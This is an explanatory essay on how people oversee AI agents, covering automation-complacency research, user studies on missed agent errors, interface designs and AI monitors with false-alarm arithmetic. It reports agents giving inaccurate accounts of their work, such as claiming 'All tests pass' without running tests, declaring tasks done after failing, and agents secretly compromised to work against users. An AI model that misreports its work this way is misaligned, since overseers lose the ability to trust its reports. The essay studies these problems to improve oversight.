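Uber's decisions had made the operator's attention the main safeguard. The company had deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car to one. The NTSB found that Uber hadn't adequately recognised the risk of complacency or developed effective measures against it. It also cited weak state oversight and the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as contributing factors.

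After the crash, Uber made the built-in Volvo systems available during automated driving. It also told investigators that, by its own estimate, its new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Both changes address the right problem because neither depends on the operator looking up.

### Better routine performance, worse failures

The Tempe case illustrates a trade-off that Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and people's workload tended to fall. But people with more automation had lower situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. Bainbridge had predicted this pattern for plant operators. These problems were most likely to appear when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing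 what to do.

Most agents are well past that point, since they both choose and carry out their actions. A more reliable agent may therefore improve safety less than its error rate suggests. Using agents can still be better than doing everything by hand, because the gains in routine work can easily outweigh the losses from rare failures.

Suppose an agent gets 10 tasks in 100 wrong and the user catches 6 of the mistakes, so 4 go uncaught. A better version gets only 5 wrong, but the user pays less attention and catches 1, so 4 still go uncaught. The user's detection rate has to fall from 60% to 20% to cancel out the improvement. If it falls by less, the better agent still leaves fewer uncaught mistakes.

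The effects of automation also depend on which part of the work it takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber studied thirty people and distinguished between generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Automating the last step helped most in normal operation but made recovery harder when the automation failed. Automating the choice went together with lower workload and higher situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

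This result does not fit neatly with the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which the drawbacks of automation began when it took over choosing what to do. The meta-analysis deserves more weight as a general guide, but the 1999 experiment suggests that some human decisions keep a person more involved than others. A person can approve an option without learning much about the situation, but doing part of the work forces them to deal with its current state.

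### What helps people stay involved

Participants in the flight simulation caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied. A company can't reasonably make its product fail on purpose to keep customers alert, but it can avoid presenting uneven performance as steady. Someone who knows that an agent handles forms well but calendars badly has a reason to watch its calendar work more closely.

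Active involvement also helps, as the navigation experiment showed. But people automate tasks to reduce their work, and an agent saves them little effort if they have to click through every page to stay informed. It makes more sense to keep the user involved in the parts where a mistake would be serious.

The evidence on practice is mixed. In the driving studies, the second takeover was about a second faster than the first. Five of the six pilots in training forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering new targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Yet the experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge of unusual situations, and regular flights seldom exposed those gaps. Sarter and Woods therefore recommend practising those situations in a simulator instead of just teaching more facts about the system.

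In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey find that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice can't overcome this. They also conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to point out.

These findings are compatible because a driver who has rehearsed a takeover can respond faster once a warning sounds, but the rehearsal doesn't make them keep watching an uneventful road. Telling users to "monitor the agent carefully" is therefore unlikely to do much on its own.

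### How far this applies to software agents

None of these experiments involved a software agent, but the findings on complacency probably transfer best. Participants in the flight simulation missed failures when they had other work to do, and people use agents mainly to free up time for other work.

Agents perform unevenly, which should keep users more alert, as varied reliability did in the simulation, but only if users see the failures. An agent whose mistakes leave no visible sign may seem consistent to a user who reads only the summary.

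The times from the driving studies don't apply well to software agents. A driver at 45 miles per hour has to steer or brake before fully understanding the situation, whereas a user can usually halt the agent before reading the trace, and can often undo what it did. Losing track of an agent is therefore often much less dangerous than losing track of a car, if somebody interrupts the agent in time.

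That condition is harder to meet with agents. The driving studies measure time from a request to take over or an event that the driver can see. An agent that has misread a date usually doesn't detect the error, so it continues without asking for help. It can also take many actions between a supervisor's checks.

Agents also fail in more varied ways. Many driving experiments repeat a small set of problems, such as a blocked lane or missing road markings, and drivers respond faster when they meet one again. An agent may address an email to the wrong person in one task and delete the wrong folder in the next. Practice with the first mistake does little to help a user recognise the second, although the same key can stop the agent in both cases.

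If an alert had sounded when the museum agent clicked on Sunday, a user in another tab could plausibly have interrupted it within a few seconds, well before it paid. Drivers take over from automated cars about as quickly.

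## Which agent errors people miss

Most agent mistakes set off no alert, so users have to find them by checking. A booking for the wrong day, for example, looks much like a booking for the right one. Users often check and still miss the error, because they can spend an hour reading the agent's messages and asking for changes without looking at the part that is wrong.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, distinguish three kinds of oversight that people tend to conflate. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do to check it, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running a test. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix errors in it.

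### An experiment with silent defects

The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, such as adding up members' charges or building class rosters. A coding agent wrote each function straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass an automatic check before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that this check covered only basic functionality.

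Each participant experienced three conditions twice each. In the first, the agent's code was correct. In the second, the code contained a silent defect, an error that broke a requirement but that the check did not catch. In the third, the code failed the check, and a comment explained what was wrong.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (One of the 72 tasks produced no usable result.) Participants with more Python skill resolved more defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

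People who missed a defect seldom suspected it. They gave 79% of their 43 failed tasks a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so confidence barely indicated whether they had resolved it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. Of the 16 participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they had resolved.

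Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Part of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defects they found and testing the repairs, so the difference doesn't show that slowing down helps people find defects. Participants also spent longer on the task with the lowest success rate (8.7 minutes) than on the one with the highest (6.1 minutes).

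### Where the checking broke down

The task with the highest success rate was a billing function that had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them. If a member paid $40 and got $40 back, the code would report a balance of $40 instead of zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks. The middle column uses the billing defect to illustrate each stage, but the counts cover all six silent defects.

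| Stage | In the billing task | Tasks that got this far |
|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond the required one | Rerunning the example from the task description | 65 |
| A check aimed at the requirements | Testing a cancelled charge | 40 |
| A check that exposes the defect | Testing a charge with an equal refund | 35 |
| Recognising what the result means | Seeing that $40 should be zero | 30 |
| Fixing the defect | Subtracting refunds and testing again | 26 |

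Participants fixed two more defects outside this sequence, at least one of them by reading the code directly.

Nearly everyone did something extra, so a manager reading their activity log would have seen them checking their work. But in 23 tasks they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Testing a cancelled charge makes more sense, but it still wouldn't have helped, because the agent's code handled cancellations correctly.

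In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. In another five, the participant had the evidence but didn't see what it meant. In the last four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Clearer test results might have helped in the five cases where the participant didn't understand the evidence, but they would have done little in the 34 where there was no evidence to understand.

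Some participants had the agent check the code as well as write it. One asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. That can work, as long as the user knows what the tests cover. Another participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper-case and lower-case letters, although the requirements said that case shouldn't matter. They tried mixed-case input themselves, and the code failed.

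Participants' success varied widely with the kind of defect. They resolved the billing defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but resolved a defect in a function for merging overlapping classes in only 1 of 12. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven. A person who checks the billing requirements one by one will reach the requirement for refunds, but probably only someone who has run into the problem before will think to check classes that share a boundary. The overall rate of 39% therefore applies to these six defects, and others could easily have produced a much higher or lower rate.

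After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, which is feedback that users rarely get at work. They then resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They checked about as often as before (91% of tasks, against 92%), but they chose better tests and interpreted them better. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement. One participant concluded from the results that there "might be a trap in the questions".

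### After a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, one user said that an AI's reference to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested whether a visible failure has this effect and how long it lasts. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful and that a single success undid this, which would fit the older research on complacency.

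The samples are very small, with the 24 tasks coming from 12 people and the 11 from six. The two groups also attempted different mixes of tasks, and a few extra attempts at the overlapping-classes defect could account for much of the gap. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty, but they estimated that difficulty from only 11 or 12 attempts per task.

Another comparison makes the result harder to interpret. People who hadn't yet met a visible failure in that round resolved 39% of silent defects. The rate was modestly higher, at 50%, right after a visible failure, but only 9% in the delayed group. If extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. Perhaps a success straight after a failure is especially reassuring, or perhaps those six people were weaker programmers. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. The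 paper gives a rate of 40% for all silent defects that followed a visible failure, which implies 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to 13. That difference of one defect matters because one group has only 11.

Dissanayake and colleagues call their finding suggestive. It would be a weak basis for deciding, for example, when an agent should remind its user to check.

### What typing, gaze and pulse revealed

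If a signal from the body or keyboard showed that a user had stopped evaluating the agent's work, a product could prompt them then. The researchers recorded several signals that might show this.

Participants spent about 62% of the time without typing on the silent defects they resolved, compared with about 43% on those they missed, which was the clearest difference between the two groups of defects. They may have used the pauses to read the code or think about unusual cases. Typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. A product that took constant typing as a sign of careful supervision would therefore often be wrong. Pauses aren't a reliable sign either, since a user at home who stops typing may have left the computer.

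Smart glasses tracked where participants looked. Across all silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes rested on fewer separate spots per minute when they resolved the defect (147) than when they did not (167). But among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other, the number was higher when they resolved the defect. The overall difference may therefore reflect differences between people more than how well they checked.

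The pulse readings from the glasses were too noisy to use. Those from a watch didn't differ between resolved and missed defects, and mostly showed people settling down as the session went on.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

Someone overseeing a web agent may have only a few seconds with a page before the next click replaces it, whereas a programmer can rerun a doubtful function with different numbers. The page itself may also be designed to mislead. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such designs, which include boxes ticked in advance and false claims that an offer is about to end. They built 16 websites with one manipulative design each. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on the other eight. Nobody told them what the study was about.

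In the study's "watch mode", overseers saw a recorded video of Operator at work, with its written plan beside it. They could pause the video, but letting it run counted as approval and skipping it counted as disagreement. They could not take over the browser or tell the agent to do something else, so the study is better evidence of how people notice and object to errors than of how they correct them.

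| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Data-sharing box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration presented as required | 40% | 25% |

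The paper's results show that oversight made people less likely to be manipulated in ten of the 16 tasks, although the paper reports 14. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions, and in the remaining two, people did worse when overseeing the agent. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so one person changes a rate by about nine percentage points.

Operator itself may also account for much of the improvement. In an earlier test without a human, it avoided 11 of the designs on its own and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings followed the same course, an overseer could succeed on those 11 tasks by letting the video play. The other five designs, in the bottom five rows of the table, are a better guide to what people add when an agent needs them. Overseers' success on those ranged from 25% to 82%.

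Some participants also avoided a manipulation without recognising it. They skipped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Skipping the task is sensible for users who can't tell exactly what is wrong, but it leaves them with nothing bought or booked.

Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. With 176 tasks in each condition, the difference is only about 12 answers, but the interviews suggest a possible reason for it. While participants worked out whether the agent had picked the cheapest product, they weren't reading the rest of the page. Four had looked only at the product the agent selected. One of them accepted its choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised that they might be too small. Eight described switching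 back and forth between the plan and the browser, and 13 had to guess why the agent had chosen what it did.

### Agents that someone has tampered with

In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to complete everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or a way to travel. Participants used agents that the researchers had secretly compromised to work against the user. Most of the agents didn't operate a browser. Afterwards, the researchers asked neutral questions that gave participants a chance to mention anything unusual.

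With only a general notice at the start, people noticed something odd 8.6% of the time and correctly identified the cause 2.7% of the time. In the web search task, the closest to what a browser agent does, they noticed something odd 9.8% of the time. A reminder beside every answer raised the overall noticing rate to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the task raised it to 25%.

The paper describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it also counts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack. Each person did three tasks, so the 8.6% is probably a share of tasks. The paper also gives two sets of group sizes for the three warnings, one with about 100 people in each group and another with 183, 60 and 60. This makes the comparison between warnings less reliable than the finding that most people noticed nothing.

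One student checked the first few items and, when they matched, trusted the rest. This method can catch an agent that makes mistakes throughout, but is likely to miss a single wrong item. Detection also seemed to depend on how much effort checking took. The interrupting alert raised detection from about 10% to 50% in the web search task, but only from 8% to 15% in the travel task. Li and colleagues think this is because a travel itinerary takes much more work to verify than a search result.

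The paper also argues that expertise can make people more vulnerable. With the general notice, technical professionals noticed something in 6.8% of cases, compared with 9.6% for other participants. The gap is small and doesn't contradict the Python experiment, where skill helped. A programmer may be good at spotting faulty code but no better than other people at noticing that somebody has interfered with an agent.

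People can also watch an agent do something harmful without noticing the harm. *Toward a Human-Centered Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2025) cites an experiment with agents that communicate with other people on a user's behalf. Most participants who observed the agent's actions directly didn't notice that it was leaking private information. A home address in a message looks harmless unless the reader considers who will receive it.

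### What the user would need to see

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They split a category when its incidents differed in what the user could have done. The same approach works for noticing errors, which fall into four classes according to the evidence a user would need. (Like usage logs, the incident reports leave out errors that nobody noticed.)

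A *visible failure* produces an obvious sign that something went wrong, such as a failed test, an error page or a declined card. The user only has to see the message and take it seriously. The failure in the Python experiment was highly visible because the failed check came with an explanation and prevented participants from handing in the work.

To spot a *departure from the request*, such as tickets for Sunday instead of Saturday, the user has to compare what the agent did with what they asked for. Wang and colleagues describe a more damaging example from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. Some mismatches are plainly visible, like the extra item in the cart, but others appear only when the user does something to reveal them, as with the ignored refund. The agent's own account can also mislead the user. In a study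 of Magentic-UI with 12 employees of a technology company, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a participant believe a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, when the cart in the browser held only two.

An *unstated assumption* fills a gap in the user's request. The result may match every word of the request and still be wrong for the user, as with the bin bags. To notice this, the user has to know that there was a choice and what the alternatives were, and the finished result may not show either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process, but such a process can easily contain an assumption that the user would have rejected.

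An *omission* is something the agent should have done but didn't. Omissions are hard to spot in a trace because it lists only the steps the agent took. In the Magentic-UI study, participants asked the agent for all the appetisers with tuna on a recipe website, and five of ten attempts gave a wrong result. In most of these, the agent had never scrolled down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible on the page. A user can't tell from a list of recipes alone whether any are missing.

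The four classes group errors by the evidence a user needs to detect them, not by difficulty. Participants resolved the billing defect 75% of the time and the overlapping-classes defect 8% of the time, though both were departures from the request. No experiment described here compares detection across all four classes.

Users can sometimes make an error easier to notice. If they name their preferred brand in the request, they can check the agent's choice against it. If they add a test for refunds, the billing defect will make that test fail. Omissions are harder to expose because someone first has to think of what is missing. If the museum is free on the first Saturday of the month and the agent never opens the page that mentions it, the user will see two correctly dated tickets and a confirmation email, with no sign of the free admission.

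## What the interface shows and when it alerts the user

If the agent never looked up whether admission was free, a record of its actions can't show that it was. Many other errors leave evidence on the screen, and the display affects whether the user finds it. Magentic-UI, the browser agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, has a text trace that lists the plan, every action and a short summary of each group of actions. Beside the trace, the user can watch the browser live or page through screenshots, and a "final answer" appears at the end. An interface can also show a status, such as "working" or "done", and notify a user who is doing something else.

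| Display | What the user can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Live view | What is on the agent's screen now | Earlier pages and the agent's reasons |
| Step-by-step trace | What the agent did, and in what order | Steps it never took, and small errors in a long list |
| Summary | What the agent believes it achieved | Most of its actions, and whether it checked the result |
| Requirements and assumptions | Whether the result fits the request, and how the agent filled the gaps | Anything missing from the list |
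| Status indicator | Whether the agent is working, waiting or finished | Whether the work is right |
| Notification | That something may need attention now | Any problem that didn't trigger it |

A live view only helps someone who is looking at the right moment. In one Magentic-UI task, the agent assumed that a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price. Two of the 12 participants noticed, one after Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching. Tang and colleagues found that even people who are watching can miss things when they look back and forth between the agent's plan and a fast-changing browser.

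The trace is still there afterwards, but it takes time to read. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes grouping actions by goal instead of listing them in order, and highlighting changes as points where the user might step in. The museum user would then see "Choose a date: Sunday" without finding one click among dozens.

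### Summaries and "done"

Most people would rather read a summary, but the agent writes that summary itself. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final messages with their tool-call logs in 5,851 coding sessions from the SWE-chat dataset and found that the messages mentioned about one action in eleven.

That figure mostly reflects how short the messages are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most four of 59 actions, or about 7%, however informative they were.

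The false claims are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. Simple matching rules had failed to settle these claims, so summaries in general are probably more accurate.

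Summaries also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. Part of this pattern comes from the score the researchers used, which was the summary's overlap with the plan minus its overlap with the log. If the log contains every planned step in order, the summary can't overlap more with the plan than with the log, so the score can't be positive. Still, a summary that matches the plan is weak evidence that the agent followed it.

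A "done" status can be even less informative. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested a desktop agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that scores results automatically. The agent fell short of full marks on 71 tasks and claimed success on 64 of those. It could have declared failure, but never did in about 9,100 calls to the model. Its claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time, barely above its 80.3% success rate across all tasks, so seeing "done" gave a user almost no new information about whether the task had succeeded.

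The trace sometimes contained better clues. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it had been "going in circles", then declared the task done. Similar remarks appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, although failed runs were also longer, which gave the agent more chances to make them.

### Errors in the full trace

In the first of three Magentic-UI studies, 12 participants each ran three tasks at once. One involved a food order, another involved tuna recipes, and the third was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 gave a wrong result.

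The aquarium task accounted for ten of the 16. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

Nine of the 12 participants found the trace too long, too repetitive or poorly organised. Some checked only the final answer, or opened the trace only when the answer looked odd. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway. Users would therefore often not look closely at a plausible answer based on an estimated price.

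### Flowchart, citations or specification

The second study tested three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could still open the full trace.

The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The *citation* display explained the answer in a paragraph whose phrases linked to screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

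| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but the study was small. The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the specification may have done best because its tasks were easier.

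People using the specification also took over two minutes longer on average. They opened the full trace eight times, compared with four times for people using the flowchart and twice for those using the citations. This extra checking may partly explain their better results. Some found the list confusing because it didn't show how the agent had reached its answer, and having to work this out may have made them look more carefully.

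Participants liked the full Magentic-UI trace least on average, but those who ranked the displays by how useful they were for checking the agent's work put it first. A product team that asked users only which display they preferred might remove the one those users would want when something went wrong.

### A faster display that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Selecting a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four answers and a version of the original for the other four.

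The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread between individual results:

*g* = (new average − old average) / standard deviation × small-sample correction

When participants recognised a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by the combined standard deviation of about 61.7 gives −0.67. Small samples tend to exaggerate this ratio, so a correction multiplies it by about 0.97, giving a *g* of −0.65. The negative sign means that participants were faster with the new interface. The researchers counted 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

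| Measure | Old interface | New interface | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | about −1.5 to 0.1 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide. The first two include no effect at all, and the third barely excludes it.

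Accuracy rose slightly, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the old interface to 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the gain came from right answers, which they rejected twice with the old interface and never with the new one. So people who found an error found it sooner with the new interface, but it didn't help them find more errors.

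The harm from the change in confidence may outweigh the benefit of the time saved. With the old interface, people who accepted an answer were less confident when it was wrong (3.64) than when it was right (5.05). With the new one, their confidence was about the same whether the answer was wrong (4.82) or right (4.71). A user who feels unsure can check again before paying, and the new interface seems to have removed that doubt.

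The ticks may partly explain this result, because the researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account. A requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met therefore still got a green tick. A real product would probably use another AI model to assign the ticks, which could catch some of these mistakes and introduce others. Participants could also use the browser to repeat the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

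### Why a reasonable process misleads

In the second study, six participants defended wrong answers because the agent's process seemed sensible. In the aquarium task, for example, a flowchart might read "open the aquarium's website, find the ticket prices, find the pass prices, multiply by four visits, compare". Most people would take the same steps, but the flowchart looks identical whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

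A sensible process shows that the agent understood what kind of task it had, but the agent may still have carried out some steps incorrectly. Evidence can also falsely reassure people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed support for every criterion they could think of. In the third study, people often checked the arithmetic, which was easy to verify, and missed an error elsewhere.

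Hiding the agent's process isn't a good solution, because seeing it also helped people find errors. One participant noticed that the agent hadn't read any reviews to check whether the reviewer had a child, which the task required. Showing the process but making the doubtful parts stand out would probably be better. With a note like "Youth price not found, estimated" at the top of the aquarium result, the user would know what to check.

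### Monitors that look for undisclosed decisions

A person or a monitor has to pick out that line from the trace. A monitor here is a second AI model that reads the agent's work and looks for decisions the user should know about. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for such monitors with three sets of 100 software examples.

- In *SpecGAP*, the researchers deleted requirements, usually four or five, from a task description but left the code unchanged. The monitor has to find important behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers, such as how to score unanswered questions.
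- In *SilentSwap*, the description is complete, but the researchers made five changes to the code that contradict it and still pass the existing tests. One example replaces a check for exact matches with a check for similar meaning.
- In *FeedbackTrace*, the monitor reads a real session from SWE-chat up to the moment before the user pushed back. It has to name the decision that the user should have been able to confirm, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

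The researchers tested eight models, first with the raw code or session and then with their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, an ordinary program that groups and links related pieces of evidence before the monitor reads them. The table shows how well the models identified the relevant behaviour or decision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Range with raw material | Range with the graph |
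|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

SpecGAP, for example, penalises false findings, and SilentSwap gives no credit to a monitor that explains fewer than four of the five changes, so these scores aren't simple percentages of decisions found. Two other AI models did the grading. All eight monitors ran with reasoning switched off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

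FeedbackTrace comes closest to what a user needs, and the graph barely raised its best score. Three monitors working from raw sessions also did worse on longer ones, pointing to the right evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. Users need the most help with long sessions because they are least likely to read them.

The benchmark also makes the monitor's job easier because its instructions state that every FeedbackTrace session contains a decision worth raising. A monitor in a real product would have to work out whether there was anything to report.

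### How an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts

Sun and colleagues tested this separately. Each set had 50 examples that warranted an alert and 50 that didn't. On FeedbackTrace, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph flagged 94% of the sessions that warranted an alert, but also 84% of those that didn't, so a user would learn little from its alerts. GLM-5.3 did much better on SpecGAP, flagging 80% of the examples that warranted an alert and 16% of the others.

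Those last figures sound fairly good, and in a sample split half and half, 83% of such a monitor's alerts would be right. In practice, the share depends on how common real problems are:

*share of alerts that are right = h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))*

Here *h* is the share of tasks with a real problem that the monitor flags, *f* is the share of harmless tasks that it flags, and *p* is the share of all tasks that have a real problem. Suppose *h* is 80%, *f* is 16% and *p* is 5%. Among 1,000 tasks, the monitor flags 40 of the 50 with a real problem and 152 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 40 of its 192 alerts (about 21%) are correct.

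| Tasks with a real problem | Right alerts per 1,000 tasks | False alerts per 1,000 tasks | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 80 | 83% |
| 20% | 160 | 128 | 56% |
| 5% | 40 | 152 | 21% |
| 1% | 8 | 158 | 5% |

Which row applies depends on the work and on what the monitor checks. Users in SWE-chat pushed back after almost half of all turns, so decisions worth raising with the user may not be rare in coding. However, much of that pushback concerned ordinary bugs or changes of mind. If a monitor checks every tool call instead of every task, the share of checks that find something worth raising will usually be much lower, because most calls in a faulty task are harmless.

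As an agent improves, a larger share of its failure alerts will be false unless the alarm improves too. The alarm that Kumar and colleagues built for their desktop agent caught 42.3% of failures and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. At the agent's failure rate of about 20%, those figures mean that roughly 61% of alerts are correct. If a better agent failed only 2% of the time and the alarm worked exactly as before, about 12% would be correct, and users would have good reason to start ignoring them.

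When the alarm caught a failure, it typically went off 31 steps before the run ended, which could leave plenty of time to intervene. Signs of difficulty, such as repeated changes of approach and unexpected screens, set off the alarm, so it is poor at catching quick failures without such signs. An agent that mistakenly books Sunday without difficulty would probably not trigger it.

Alerts can go to another AI model first, so that a false alarm uses computing time instead of the user's attention. When Kumar and colleagues passed flagged runs to a stronger model, the number of fully solved tasks rose from 290 to 305.

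False alerts are also acceptable when alerts are quick to check and a mistake would do serious harm. If one alert in five is right and each takes 20 seconds to check, the user spends an average of 100 seconds checking for each real problem found. That is worthwhile before a non-refundable payment, but not for a file that the user can restore with a click.

### When to interrupt

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of dividing up scarce attention. A system must weigh the delay and distraction of interrupting the user against the risk that the agent does something irreversible.

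Research on office work generally favours interrupting people between tasks. Someone who has just sent an email can turn to the agent without remembering a half-written sentence. Software can sometimes detect these moments, for example when the user closes a document.

Whether an alert can wait depends on how much time the user has to intervene. If the user needs three more minutes to finish an email, but the agent has chosen Sunday, which may be the wrong day, and will pay in 40 seconds, the alert has to appear immediately. If the harness is already holding the payment for approval, the alert can wait until the user has sent the email, though this may delay the payment. If the agent has only picked an odd file name, a line in the final summary is enough.

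Alerts can also be timed to breaks in the agent's work. If an agent buying tickets alerts the user after it has finished choosing them, the user can check the date, number and price together. An alert after each choice would interrupt the user three times. The user's check has to come before the agent pays.

The wording of the alert also matters. "Your task needs attention" leaves the user to search the trace, while "Sunday selected, you asked for Saturday" lets them understand the problem almost immediately. In the experiment with tampered agents, people usually noticed nothing odd even when a warning interrupted the task, so getting someone's attention is not enough.

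### Several agents at once

People who don't have to watch one agent continuously can run several. Fan-out is a simple estimate from robotics research of how many machines one person can supervise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich. It uses *neglect time*, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *interaction time*, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it each time.

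*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

If an agent can work unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 10/2 + 1, or six. While one agent works for 10 minutes, the user can attend to five others, then return to the first just as it needs attention again.

Measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, varies a great deal with the task. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier experiments by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson et al., 2022) puts the practical range at four to eight semi-autonomous robots, but notes that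 operators often can't directly control more than one during complex tasks.

The figure of six assumes that the agents need attention in perfect rotation. Real agents finish early or late, so sometimes two need the user at once and one has to wait. If the working and attention times follow exponential distributions with means of 10 and 2 minutes, the standard queueing formula for one person looking after several machines gives an average wait of about 2.8 minutes. Each agent's cycle then takes an average of 14.8 minutes instead of 12, so six agents do the work of about 4.8. At other times no agent needs attention, so the user is also idle almost a fifth of the time.

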